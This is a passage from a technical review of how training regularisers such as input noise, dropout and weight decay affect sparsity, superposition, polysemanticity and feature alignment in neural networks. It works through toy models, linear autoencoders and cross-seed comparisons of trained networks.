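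Their appendix makes this more puzzling. In a ReLU network, a unit that is off contributes nothing to the output's sensitivity, so the penalty should favour switching units off. Gradient descent probably can't reduce the penalty this way. The slope of a ReLU is 0 or 1, and a small change to a unit's bias almost never switches it from one to the other. The penalty's gradient with respect to the bias is therefore zero nearly everywhere, so the penalty doesn't lower the bias during training. Real noise, by contrast, pushes some copies of an input across the threshold but not others, so a small change in the bias changes the average loss. The Taylor expansion assumes a smooth function, but a ReLU isn't smooth at the threshold, where these effects occur.

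### A ReLU unit near its threshold

Bricken and colleagues therefore derived the effect without assuming small noise. Let z be the total going into a hidden unit when the input is clean. Gaussian noise on the inputs adds Gaussian noise to z, with a standard deviation of σ times the length of the unit's incoming weight vector. The noise on z is symmetric, but the ReLU cuts off everything below zero, so near the threshold the upward errors no longer cancel the downward ones. The average activation rises by

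∫ N(u)(u − |z|) du, taken from |z| to infinity,

where N is the density of the noise on z. Measuring everything in standard deviations of that noise gives these values:

| Clean total z | Chance that noise flips the unit | Rise in average activation | Mean squared error of the activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| −1 | 16% | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 50% | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 16% | 0.08 | 0.76 |
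| 2 | 2% | 0.01 | 0.96 |

Bricken and colleagues read three pressures from this calculation.

The first is to stay off. A unit well below its threshold blocks almost all of the noise, and a unit well above it passes almost all of it on. This is the firmest of the three. (The appendix formula for a unit that is off squares the noise itself instead of the amount by which it exceeds the threshold. At z = −1 this overstates the error about fivefold, so the correct formula makes the case for staying off even stronger.)

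The second is to clear the threshold by a wide margin when the unit does switch on. This follows less directly, because the rise in average activation, though largest at the threshold, enters the loss multiplied by the network's remaining error, which can have either sign. The squared error of an active unit also grows as the unit moves away from the threshold, a trade-off Bricken and colleagues acknowledge. The better argument is that a wide margin makes the unit more reliable, since a unit two standard deviations above its threshold stays on for 98% of noisy copies. Larger weights don't help, because they amplify the noise as much as the signal. The unit needs a filter that responds strongly to a particular pattern and a negative bias that keeps it off otherwise.

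The third pressure is for units to specialise. The loss contains a term for every pair of units that depends on whether their errors are correlated. Two units with the same incoming weights receive the same noise, so if each passes on half of a feature, the output is as noisy as it would be with one unit. If they instead compute the feature from different pixels, their noise is independent and averaging halves its variance.

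Exact copies of a unit don't help against input noise, whereas under dropout four copies cut the penalty to a quarter.

### Sparse activity and edge filters on CIFAR-10

In their main experiments, Bricken and colleagues trained an autoencoder with one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units to reproduce a clean input from a noisy version of it. They used 50,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each input was either an image's 3,072 raw pixel values or 256 numbers that another trained network produced from the image.

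Fewer units were active for any one image as noise increased. On the 256-number inputs, nearly all the units converged to the same negative bias and the same length of incoming weight vector, and the number of active units varied less between batches. Replacing the separate biases with a single shared one made almost no difference. No units were dead (off for every input), so the sparsity came from units responding to different images.

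When the networks were trained on raw pixels without noise, their filters looked random. Adding noise turned many of them into Gabor filters (small striped patches that respond to edges at one angle) or centre-surround filters (which respond to a spot that contrasts with its surroundings). These first appeared at σ = 0.3 according to the paper's text, but at 0.1 according to its captions. They were clearest at 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5. By 0.8 the reconstructions had lost much of their detail, so some of the clearest filters came from networks doing a rather different task from ordinary reconstruction.

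As with the original dropout pictures, the evidence is mostly visual. Bricken and colleagues tried to quantify specialisation but found no satisfactory measure. Their Gabor filters were less orthogonal to one another than the random-looking filters were. They did confirm that the noise-induced errors of different units overlapped less after training with more noise.

After 800 epochs (passes through the data) with noise, the researchers gradually reduced it to zero over the next 800. The units stayed about as sparse as before, and reconstruction was about as good as in networks trained without noise. In a version that classified the images, 66% of units were active without noise in training, 55% after training with σ = 0.1 and 45% after σ = 0.3. Validation accuracy, on held-out images, was 93.4% without noise and 94.3% for both noisy versions. So networks can perform about equally well on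 clean data with dense or sparse hidden layers, and the noise early in training affected which kind they ended up with.

Noise doesn't always make networks sparse. With plain gradient descent, a low learning rate and large batches, networks trained on the 256-number inputs kept about half of their units active despite the noise. Networks trained on raw pixels still became sparse under these settings.

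Mislabelled examples can also produce sparse activity, so it is not specific to input noise. In *Regularization by Misclassification in ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), Cornacchia, Hazła and colleagues trained a network with 240 hidden units and replaced the label with a random one at a fifth of training steps. With this label noise, about 47 units were active for a typical input, compared with 94 without it, and test error was 21% instead of 49%.

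### Noise inside the network

An earlier paper had already reported that noise makes activity sparser. In *Analyzing noise in autoencoders and deep networks*, Poole, Sohl-Dickstein and Ganguli (2014) added noise at several points in a network and calculated the penalty for each. Their formula for input noise contains a mistake, which Bricken and colleagues corrected with their help. The formula for noise on hidden activations is exact if the output is linear and the loss is squared error: the penalty is the sum over hidden units of the noise variance times |wᵢ|², where wᵢ holds the unit's outgoing weights. The kind of noise therefore matters a good deal:

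| Noise on hidden unit i | Variance | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian of fixed size | σ² | σ² Σ\|wᵢ\|² |
| Gaussian that grows with the activation | hᵢ | Σ hᵢ\|wᵢ\|² |
| Dropout at rate r | hᵢ² r/(1 − r) | r/(1 − r) · Σ hᵢ²\|wᵢ\|² |

The first penalty is weight decay on the outgoing weights. The second is proportional to the activations, so it pushes small activations to zero, as an explicit sparsity penalty would. The third is the dropout penalty described earlier.

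The penalties also differ in how much a network can reduce them by rescaling, without changing its output. Making the hidden activations ten times larger and the outgoing weights ten times smaller cuts the first penalty to a hundredth and the second to a tenth, but leaves the dropout penalty unchanged. When Bricken and colleagues added fixed-size noise before the second or third layer of a three-layer network, training similarly enlarged the weights and biases of the earlier layers until the noise was small by comparison.

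Poole and colleagues tested the effects of noise on an MNIST classifier with two hidden layers of 1,200 ReLU units. It made 154 test errors without noise, 110 with dropout, 92 with noise that grew with the activation, and 85 with fixed Gaussian noise. All three kinds of noise made the activations sparser and less correlated in both layers. Dropout gave the sparsest first layer and fixed Gaussian noise the sparsest second layer. Since the noisy networks were also better classifiers, this experiment alone doesn't show whether the activations changed because of the noise itself or because the networks had found a better solution.

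Noise also spread the variance of the activations over more directions, but Marshall and Kirchner reported that more dropout generally concentrates it in fewer. The networks and tasks differed, but the disagreement means that a flatter or steeper spectrum is not a reliable sign that a network was trained with noise.

In smaller MNIST autoencoders with 250 hidden units, Poole and colleagues found that more input noise produced filters covering larger local areas, and more noise on the hidden units produced filters resembling whole strokes. The first result fits the pooling argument from Bishop's penalty, but less well with Bricken and colleagues' suggestion that centre-surround filters appear at high noise because they cover less of the image and so pick up less noise.

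Bricken and colleagues also tried a small language model in the style of GPT-2. It had three blocks, each with an attention layer, which moves information between words, and an MLP layer, which is an ordinary feedforward network applied at each word. They added noise in front of every MLP layer for the first 200,000 training steps and then trained without it until step 1.7 million. At the end, these were the shares of active units and the accuracy in predicting the next token:

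| Noise in early training (σ) | MLP layer 1 | MLP layer 2 | MLP layer 3 | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17% | 18% | 30% | 43.7% |
| 0.8 | 16% | 6% | 19% | 44.2% |
| 3 | 6% | 2% | 14% | 44.0% |
| 8 | 1% | 0.1% | 6% | 42.0% |

At σ = 3, the share of active units in the second layer fell from 18% to 2% with no loss of validation accuracy, and no units were dead. This is the paper's strongest result on whether regularisation changes which features a network learns, because the models perform almost equally well and the difference persisted through a long period of training without noise. But it shows only that fewer units respond at a time. Bricken and colleagues did not examine what those units respond to, so the model may represent the same features with fewer neurons, or it may represent different features.

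In the three-layer network, early input noise left validation accuracy the same or slightly better. Only AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, lost much accuracy. Trained without noise, it reached 82% on CIFAR-10 validation images. With noise on the pixels in the first part of training, its accuracy was about 20 points lower, even though it then trained for 2,000 epochs without noise and fitted the training images perfectly. Even the smallest noise level tested, σ = 0.5, reduced accuracy to 61%.

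AlexNet's sparsity was also misleading, because it came from dead units. Switching to other optimisers (procedures that turn gradients into weight updates) left fewer dead units or none, but didn't restore accuracy. Dead units were a wider problem with Adam, a popular optimiser that bases each update partly on an average of past gradients. In an autoencoder with 1,000 hidden units and σ = 3, almost none were dead when the loss and sparsity levelled off around epoch 800. As training continued, about 92% died without affecting the loss. Bricken and colleagues suspect that Adam keeps updating inactive units with outdated averages.

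A layer where 8% of the units respond to every image and the rest are dead has similar average activity to a layer where every unit responds to 8% of the images. The two layers have very different sets of features, so anyone who measures sparsity also needs to count dead units.

### What weight decay fixes in a linear autoencoder

The effect of weight decay is easiest to see in an autoencoder without ReLUs. An encoder matrix W₁ maps the input to k hidden units, and a decoder matrix W₂ maps them back. The autoencoder reconstructs the input best when it keeps the k principal directions of the data, which are the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. Kunin, Bloom and colleagues (2019), in *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders*, worked out how much of the hidden layer this determines.

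Without a penalty, minimising a linear autoencoder's reconstruction error fixes only the subspace spanned by the principal directions, not how the hidden layer represents them. For any invertible matrix G, replacing the encoder weights W₁ with GW₁ and the decoder weights W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ leaves the reconstruction unchanged. The hidden layer can therefore stretch, skew or mix the principal directions in any way that the decoder can undo.

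A weight penalty adds λ times the sum of all squared weights to the loss. With one input and one hidden unit, the weights 1 and 1 give the same product as 2 and ½, but their squares add up to 2 instead of 4.25, so the penalty favours equal weights. Kunin and colleagues proved that with more units, the decoder becomes the transpose of the encoder, so each weight has the same value in both directions. The only changes that still leave the loss the same are rotations and reflections of the hidden layer. The singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorisation, can then recover the principal directions from the decoder.

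Weight decay fixes the principal directions but doesn't give each one its own unit. Rotating the hidden layer by 45 degrees, for example, leaves the sum of squared weights unchanged, so the units can still carry arbitrary mixtures of these directions. Dropout, by contrast, favours rotations that make all units equally important. *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020) analyses a penalty with a different strength for each hidden unit, which removes the free rotation because it now matters which unit carries the strongest direction.

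Weight decay also affects how much of each direction survives. Let s be the strength of a principal direction, meaning the sum of the squared values of the data along it. Weight decay reconstructs a fraction 1 − λ/s of the direction, and nothing at all if s is below λ. Input noise on the same autoencoder adds a penalty on the product W₂W₁ instead. This leaves the hidden layer as free as having no penalty, and reconstructs a fraction 1/(1 + λ/s). With λ = 10:

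| Strength of the direction | Reconstructed with input noise | Reconstructed with weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 90% |
| 25 | 71% | 60% |
| 4 | 29% | 0% |

Although the two settings aren't equally strong in any general sense, they do differ in kind, because input noise shrinks weak features whereas weight decay removes them. In the hidden layer, weight decay subtracts λ from each strength. With λ = 10, strengths of 100 and 25 become 90 and 15, so the stronger direction goes from four times as strong as the weaker one to six times.

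Kunin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data and on MNIST. In an autoencoder with nine hidden units, the directions extracted from the decoder matched the principal directions of the digits only when training penalised the encoder and decoder matrices separately.

Two unregularised linear autoencoders can reach the same loss even though the distances between their representations of the inputs are completely different. With weight decay, the best solutions differ only by a rotation or reflection, so these distances are the same in all of them. Some of the difference between a network trained with weight decay and one trained without it may therefore be arbitrary stretching that the penalty has removed.

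Rotating the units of a ReLU layer generally changes the network's output, but splitting a unit into copies can leave both the output and the weight penalty unchanged. Suppose one unit has an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, so that its squared weights add up to 2. Four copies, each with incoming and outgoing weights of ½, together produce the same output, and their squared weights also add up to 2. Weight decay therefore neither rewards nor discourages such copies. Of the three regularisers, only dropout directly rewards them.

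### Weight decay and superposition

An autoencoder with a ReLU can hold sparse features in superposition, so weight decay might also affect how many features it packs in.

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, varied weight decay in a small model that compresses 1,000 features, some much more common than others, into 10 to 100 dimensions and reconstructs them through a ReLU. After training, each feature's vector had a length near either 0 or 1, so they counted a feature as represented if its vector was longer than ½. With strong weight decay, the model represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions and ignored the rest. At the other end of the weight decay range, it represented nearly all 1,000.

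Weight decay removes the rarest features first, for a reason similar to the one in the linear case. Representing a feature requires a vector of length about 1, which weight decay penalises equally whether the feature is common or rare. But representing the feature reduces the error by an amount proportional to how often it occurs.

The scale runs from −1 to 1. Negative values pull every feature's vector towards a length of exactly 1, which encourages the network to represent every feature rather than simply reversing weight decay. Liu and colleagues used −1 for their main results on strong superposition, so those results do not show the effect of merely turning weight decay off.

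They also examined the output layers of open language models from four families, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Treating each token as a feature, they found strong superposition in all of the models, although none had a rule pulling vectors to unit length. They expect weight decay to reduce superposition in language models but did not test this by training models with and without it.

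Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, found a different effect when features are correlated. Liu and colleagues drew their features independently, so the network could reduce its weights only by dropping or shrinking some features. Correlated features can help to reconstruct one another. In the extreme case where two features always occur together, giving each its own direction takes two vectors of length 1, whose squared lengths add up to 2. If the features share one direction, each vector needs a length of only 0.71, because each feature supplies half of the other's reconstruction. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the squared lengths add up to 1.

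Prieto and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words appear in passages from Wikipedia. If a model represents every word separately and uses the ReLU to filter out interference, the squared lengths of its word vectors must add up to about 10,000. The total only needs to be about the number of hidden dimensions, 800 in one model, if the model exploits correlations between words instead. Weight decay penalises this total, so it favours the second solution. Related words formed clusters in a model with only 200 dimensions. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, but adding weight decay brought them back. In these models, "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas", and the ReLU suppresses most false positives when "Christmas" is absent.

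On this evidence, weight decay changes the kind of superposition without necessarily reducing it. But the comparison with and without decay relies on judging two-dimensional maps of the word vectors by eye. The clusters also don't show that the model represents each word well, because words it reconstructed poorly formed clusters too.

The two papers' criteria would also give different feature counts for the same model. If 10,000 words share a total squared length of 800, the average vector has a length of about 0.28. Liu and colleagues would call such a word unrepresented, even if the model reconstructed it accurately using its neighbours. Part of the apparent effect of weight decay on the number of features could therefore come from the cut-off at ½.

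*The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking* (2026) links stronger weight decay to denser superposition in the space of weights. It studies networks that learn several tasks at once, and reports that solutions needed about 4.3 dimensions of that space with weight decay of 0.5 or more, compared with about 6.3 at 0.3. A network can confine its solution to fewer directions in weight space while its layers represent the same number of features, so this result doesn't contradict the finding of Liu and colleagues, although it seems to point the other way.

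## Testing regularisers in small models whose true features are known

Nobody has a list of the true features for a network trained on photographs or text, so it is hard to tell whether a regulariser has removed a feature, mixed it with others or only moved it to different neurons. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem by generating the features themselves and training a very small network to compress them. Others have since added dropout to the same network.

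### The ReLU output model

Each input x is a list of n numbers, and each number is, by definition, one feature. A feature is absent (0) with a fixed probability, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into m hidden neurons, with m smaller than n, and then rebuilds it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction wᵢ of feature i. The loss is the sum of the squared errors on each feature, weighted by the feature's importance. Because the features are known, W directly shows how the network represents them. The network represents feature i if wᵢ has length near 1 and does not if the length is near 0. The angles between the vectors show which features share dimensions.

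When only feature j is present, output i receives (wᵢ·wⱼ)xⱼ before the bias. If i and j are different features, this is interference. The final ReLU removes negative interference, and a negative bias can remove small positive amounts. Without the ReLU, the network does best by keeping only the m most important features. Elhage and colleagues found that a network with the ReLU did the same when features were dense, but represented more features than it had dimensions when they were sparse. As sparsity increased, the extra features appeared first in opposite pairs, as in the code h = f₁ − f₂, and then in tighter arrangements.

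For example, five sparse features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon. If their vectors have length 1, a feature of value 1 adds 0.31 to each of its two neighbours and −0.81 to each of the other two, and the ReLU sets the −0.81 to zero.

The hidden layer has no activation function, so the network has no preferred axes. The output depends on W only through WᵀW, and rotating W leaves this unchanged, since (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀW for any rotation R. The pentagon can therefore sit at any angle to the two neurons. As in the linear autoencoder, weight decay doesn't change this.

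Dropout acts on h, between the two uses of W:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀMWx + b)

Here M is a diagonal matrix whose diagonal entries are 0 for dropped neurons and 1/(1 − r) for the others. Rotating the code turns M into RᵀMR, which is generally a different matrix, so the loss with dropout can depend on the angle. If trained networks end up at some angles more often than others only when dropout is used, dropout is responsible.

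### Fewer features in superposition

Edoardo Pona made this change in a project for the Alignment Jam, a research event. The first models had two hidden neurons and five features, whose importance fell exponentially from first to last. Without dropout, the models behaved as Elhage and colleagues had described, representing two features at right angles when the features were dense and all five in a pentagon when they were sparsest. With dropout at r = 0.4, the models progressed only as far as arranging features in opposite pairs, and never represented all five. The pairs also lay along the neuron axes.

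Models with 20 features and five hidden neurons showed the same reduction in superposition when features were sparse. At r = 0.15, the amount of superposition and the reconstruction quality were both between their values at r = 0 and r = 0.4.

Dropout made the reconstructions worse, possibly because it slowed training and left the models at an earlier stage. To test this, Pona trained the dropout models for longer, but they still did not match the performance of the others. Pona also trained a model without dropout, stopping when it reached the dropout model's loss, and it still had much more superposition than the dropout model. This second test is the most convincing part of the study because it rules out the explanation that any model with that loss would have the same amount of superposition.

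Pona's explanation for the reduction is that a feature spread over n neurons escapes the mask with probability only (1 − r)ⁿ. As with the linear readout earlier, this counts how often dropout touches a feature and ignores how far the output moves. A rough calculation gives a less dramatic picture. Suppose that one feature is present at a time, with value 1, that the biases are zero, and that every represented feature has the best possible vector length. The average squared error over the five features is then:

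| Arrangement in two dimensions | No dropout | r = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Two opposite pairs on the axes, fifth feature ignored | 0.20 | 0.52 |

Dropout removes most of the pentagon's advantage without making it worse than the pairs. The calculation leaves out two things that could make it worse. First, several features may be present together, which gives a pentagon more interference. Second, a pentagon benefits from a negative bias, which works best when the size of the interference is predictable. Random masks make it unpredictable, whereas opposite pairs on the axes never produce positive interference, whichever neurons survive.

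### An exception for dense features

Pona found the reverse when features were dense and unequal in importance. Dropout led the network to represent some of the less important features weakly, which slightly increased superposition. Pona suggests that dropout shortens the feature vectors, so overlaps between them do less harm.

Another, more direct reason is that dropout noise grows with a neuron's activity, and a dense feature with values between 0 and 1 keeps its neuron active all the time. For a neuron that carries one such feature with a weight of 1, the average squared activation is 0.33, of which 0.25 comes from the average and only 0.08 from the variation that carries information. Giving a second, unimportant feature a weight of −0.1 on the same neuron lowers the average activation, and the output bias makes up the difference. At r = 0.4, this reduces the expected error on the first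 feature by about 0.03 and adds about 0.001 of interference from the second.

This could explain why Pona saw the exception only with unequal importance. If all features are equally important and always present, even a network without dropout gains nothing by keeping a few of them separate. Such a network represents the features along arbitrary directions, as Elhage and colleagues note, so dropout has no clean arrangement to disturb.

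The usual measure of dimensions per feature can be misleading under dropout. Elhage and colleagues estimate the number of represented features by summing the squared lengths of all the feature vectors, then divide m, the number of neurons, by that sum. Dropout shortens the vectors even when it changes nothing else, which raises the result. With zero bias and a dropout rate of r = 0.4, the best squared length for a feature with its own neuron is 0.6. Five features on five neurons then appear to use 1.67 dimensions each, although each uses exactly one. If the features are always present, the bias does more of the reconstruction and the figure rises to 3.7.

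Pona noticed that the statistic did not match the plots of individual features when features were dense, and suspected that partly represented features were the cause. But in that case the statistic gave fewer dimensions per feature with dropout, so shorter vectors alone cannot explain the mismatch. The capacity Cᵢ defined earlier, at least, does not change when all the vectors shrink by the same factor.

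### Towards the axes or away from them

A second researcher used the ReLU output model to test whether dropout gives the model preferred axes. All the features in these experiments were equally important, and each was present in a fifth of the inputs. The researcher recorded the direction of the longest feature vector in each of many trained models with two hidden neurons.

Without dropout, these directions were spread evenly around the circle. At low dropout rates they avoided the neuron axes, but above about 50% they gathered along them. In models with more hidden neurons, the directions also aligned with the axes at high dropout rates when features were sparse, but this alignment was weak or absent when features were dense.

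Another researcher found that the kurtosis of the activations, a measure of how heavy-tailed their distribution is, rises with the dropout rate, as one would expect if more neurons each carry a single sparse feature. The comparison between rates matters more here than the value itself, because a mixture of a few sparse features can exceed the Gaussian value of 3 however the features are oriented relative to the neurons.

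These results agree with Pona's that dropout can align features with neurons, but differ on the dropout rate at which this happens. Pona's features already lay along the axes at r = 0.4, whereas alignment appeared at about 50% in the second set of experiments. An obvious difference between the experiments is that the features in Pona's two-neuron models were unequally important. Pona also trained models with equally important features, but reported only how much superposition they had, not whether their features lay along the axes.

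The disagreement may also come from training. Elhage and colleagues warn that gradient descent has particular trouble with two-dimensional hidden layers, and they had to fit each model several times and keep the one with the lowest loss. A few example models may therefore happen to be poor solutions, and a large sample of directions may mix good solutions with failed ones. A useful repeat of the experiment would vary the dropout rate and feature importance separately, and plot each model's loss next to its angle.

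### Two features and two neurons

One can work out the preference exactly for two features on two neurons. Let both vectors have length 1 and meet at right angles, let the biases be zero, and suppose that only the first feature is present, with value 1. On the axes, the first feature uses the first neuron. Rotated by 45 degrees, it puts 0.71 on each neuron, and the second feature's vector is (−0.71, 0.71). With r = 0.5, each surviving neuron doubles, and the four masks are equally likely. The two outputs, before the final ReLU, are:

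| Neurons kept | On the axes | Rotated by 45 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| First only | 2, 0 | 1, −1 |
| Second only | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Neither | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The correct outputs are 1 and 0. When the features lie on the axes, the first output has an average squared error of 1 and the second has none. With a linear output, the rotated code has an average squared error of 0.5 on each, so the total is still 1. Spreading the feature halves the noise on its own output and moves the other half to the second output.

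The ReLU breaks the tie by turning the −1 into 0, which halves the error on the absent feature from 0.5 to 0.25 and lowers the total to 0.75. Dropout therefore favours the rotated code, in which both neurons are mixed.

This is consistent with features avoiding the axes at low rates, and it suggests why dense features showed little effect. When features are nearly always present, positive biases and signals keep most outputs above zero, so the ReLU seldom clips them and the model is close to linear. In a linear model, dropout does not favour one rotation of equally strong features over another.

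The alignment with the axes at high dropout rates remains unexplained. At dropout rate r, the error is r/(1 − r) on the axes and three quarters of that after the rotation. The absolute difference grows with r, so by this calculation alone dropout should push features away from the axes more strongly at r = 0.8 than at r = 0.2.

Adding more features removes the preference without reversing it. Suppose four features form two opposite pairs, again with one feature present at a time. When the mask sends noise from one pair to the other, the noise is positive for one member and negative for the other, so the ReLU clips it from one output but leaves an equal amount on the opposite output. The total error is then r/(1 − r) at every angle. Something else must therefore pull the pairs onto the axes, such as inputs with several features present, nonzero biases or the course of training.

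The result also differs from the earlier comparison, in which dropout favoured aligned codes for rare features. Dropout did so because the hidden neurons had ReLUs. In the ReLU output model, hidden activations can be negative because the ReLU is applied only to the output. So neither set of experiments tests the prediction about ReLU layers, even though both used sparse features and a ReLU.

### Mixed neurons when there are neurons to spare

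Pona and the second researcher trained networks with fewer neurons than features. In *Incidental polysemanticity*, Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues (2023) instead studied networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own, and found that some neurons still ended up representing two features.

Their model is similar, but has at least as many hidden neurons as features and no biases. Each training input contains exactly one feature, with value 1. The loss includes an L1 penalty, which is λ times the sum of the absolute hidden activations. Three terms then drive the change in a feature's vector:

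- The reconstruction error lengthens the vector until its length is 1, changing each weight in proportion to its current size.
- Interference pushes apart any two vectors less than 90 degrees apart.
- The L1 penalty pulls every nonzero weight towards zero at the same constant rate, whatever its size.

Proportional growth and constant shrinkage produce a winner-take-all process. If |wᵢ| is the length of the feature's weight vector, weights larger than λ/(1 − |wᵢ|²) grow and smaller ones shrink. With λ = 0.001 and a squared length of 0.99, the threshold is 0.1, so a weight of 0.3 grows while a weight of 0.05 shrinks. As the small weights disappear, the squared length approaches 1 and the threshold rises, until a single neuron represents the feature. This is usually the neuron that had the largest weight for the feature at random initialisation.

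Two features have the same largest neuron with probability 1/m. If their weights on it have the same sign, they interfere, and the feature with the larger weight keeps the neuron. If the signs are opposite, the features interfere only negatively, which the output ReLU removes. Both then stay on that neuron, and it becomes polysemantic. With n features, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and half of the collisions have opposite signs, so the expected number of polysemantic neurons is about

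n²/(4m)

Lecomte and colleagues trained models with 256 features and between 256 and 4,096 neurons, and found that this formula was fairly accurate. It predicts 64 polysemantic neurons in a model with 256 neurons, and four in a model with 4,096, which has 16 neurons for every feature. Reducing the expected number to one would take about 16,000 neurons.

Sharing a neuron does no harm in this model because two features never occur together. If they did, their contributions to the neuron would cancel and the network would lose both. One reader objected that if features occurred together at a realistic rate, polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero. The researchers accepted that the assumption matters, but replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together in practice.

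Occasional co-occurrence might not separate a pair of features that has already formed. Moving a small weight δ to a free neuron raises the L1 penalty by about λδ but reduces the error on inputs with both features only in proportion to δ², so the total loss rises when δ is small enough. Co-occurrence could still prevent the pair from forming earlier in training, but finding out how often it does would require an experiment that varies the rate of co-occurrence.

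*What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte et al.) extends the result to noise in the hidden layer, which can also lock in accidental overlaps. The type of noise must matter, because independent Gaussian noise of equal size on every neuron has the same distribution in every direction, so it cannot favour the neuron axes in a model with a linear hidden layer.

Dropout does distinguish the axes, but in this model it should work against the winner-take-all process. Suppose again that one feature is present at a time and that all vectors have length 1. With one neuron for each feature, the dropout penalty is r/(1 − r). There are two natural ways to use spare neurons. Giving each feature its own group of m/n neurons, with equal weights, multiplies the penalty by n/m. Spreading every feature evenly over all m neurons, with signs that keep the vectors at right angles, multiplies it by (n + 1)/(2m).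 With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, the factors are 0.063 and 0.031, so spreading the features gives about half the penalty of grouping the neurons.

Spare neurons reduce the penalty in both codes, but by about twice as much when every neuron carries every feature, because the ReLU clips half of the interference noise. An L1 penalty leaves a few neurons with two features each, whereas dropout favours a code in which every neuron mixes features. Both regularisers make neurons polysemantic without superposition, so counting polysemantic neurons is not enough to tell whether the mixing is an accident of initialisation or an arrangement that lowers the loss.

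### What carries over to trained networks

The firmest conclusions from small models are about what can happen. A single reproducible example is enough to prove that dropout can create preferred axes in a layer that had none, or that neurons can be polysemantic even when there are enough of them. It doesn't show how often either happens in a large network. Elhage and colleagues write that it is very unclear what generalises from their models, and they think the regular shapes are probably at least partly peculiar to the toy setting.

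An effect found in a small model may also occur in a larger one but in a different direction, because the direction can depend on details that look minor. Shi and colleagues describe a network with 50 hidden neurons that had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. Trained on squared error, the network computed half of the features and dropped the rest. When the loss raised errors to the fourth power, the network spread the error over all 100, with each feature using five to seven neurons. A regulariser that reduces superposition under one loss might therefore not do so under another. Liu and colleagues note that their version of the toy model differs from language models in architecture, data and loss, and leaves out the transformer layers.

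The location of dropout also limits the comparison. The hidden layer of the ReLU output model is most like the places in a transformer where dropout acts on a vector before any ReLU or similar function, such as the output of an attention layer. If nothing else there distinguishes the axes from other directions, dropout could do so. In the hidden layer of an ordinary feedforward network, the activation function already distinguishes the axes, and the preference for mixed codes could reverse.

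Finally, these models train on randomly generated data, so they have no small fixed training set to memorise. This makes the effect of the noise easy to isolate, but it excludes the overfitting that dropout is meant to prevent. In Pona's experiments, dropout only made reconstruction worse. In a network that does overfit, dropout may also change the features by stopping the network from learning accidental patterns, and the toy models can't be used to estimate that effect. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) reports a small test consistent with Pona's results, in which dropout cut the effective number of features by up to half in small networks trained on a parity task, and by less in wider ones.

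## Setting up a fair comparison between trained networks

Outside toy models, there are no known features to check against, so evidence about a regulariser has to come from comparing networks trained with and without it. But networks also differ when only the random seed for training changes. The size of this difference, called the seed baseline, can be large. In *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019), on average 40–60% of the most important interpretable units differed between seeds of the same model. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) describes runs that differed only in their seed. Their representations diverged early in pretraining and stayed different.

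### Planning the runs

The first decision is which sense of difference to test, because it determines what to record. Measuring distances between inputs can reveal a change in geometry, but the axes can change completely and leave those distances unchanged, as in the earlier rotation example. A researcher who tests all five senses and reports whichever one changed will probably find a difference by chance.

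Each condition needs several networks trained with different seeds. Ideally, the seed controls everything random about training: the starting weights, the order of the examples and the dropout masks. Varying only one of these can understate the baseline variation between networks trained under the same condition.

The comparison should include several dropout rates, because the effect of dropout may not grow steadily with the rate. In the two-neuron toy models, low and high rates had opposite effects on alignment with the axes, so an experiment with a single rate would have found only one of them.

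The choice of layers also matters, both for applying dropout and for measuring its effects. In *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained image classifiers with nine different objectives, including one with dropout on the penultimate layer only. (Their ρ is the probability of keeping a unit, so the values they tried correspond to dropout rates r between 0.15 and 0.4.) As a baseline, they compared networks trained on the same objective from different starting weights. Relative to that baseline, the objectives differed consistently only in the last third of the network.

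Dropout can have opposite effects on a network's input and output layers. In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) trained 1,000 small MNIST classifiers without dropout and 1,000 with dropout (r = 0.2) on the hidden layers, with nearly the same accuracy in both groups. Lässig then shuffled a network's ten output neurons and tried to identify each neuron's digit using only the similarities between the neurons' weights, which were compared with the average pattern of similarities in five other networks. In tests on ten networks per condition, this method identified all the neurons in networks trained with dropout but only 38% of those in networks trained without it, so dropout made the output weights much more consistent across seeds. In the input layer, a decoder used similar information to predict each pixel's distance from the centre of the image, and it explained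 84% of the variance without dropout and 70% with it.

When recording activations, the researcher should run every network on the same inputs and switch dropout off, because its random masks would otherwise add noise only to the networks trained with dropout.

### Ninety networks on CIFAR-10

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, followed most of this plan. They trained ten networks at each of nine dropout rates from 0 to 0.8, all with the same nine-layer convolutional architecture and for 350 epochs on CIFAR-10. Networks with different seeds had different starting weights but saw the examples in the same order. The paper's main text does not specify which layers received dropout.

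They compared networks as follows:

1. They showed a network 1,000 test images, 100 from each class, and recorded one layer's activations for each image.
2. For every pair of images, they calculated a distance: one minus the correlation between the two activation patterns. The resulting table is a representational dissimilarity matrix, which contains 499,500 distinct distances.
3. They correlated one network's distances with those of another network and squared the result. This gives the share of variance that the two matrices have in common.
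4. They averaged this figure over the 45 possible pairs among ten networks.

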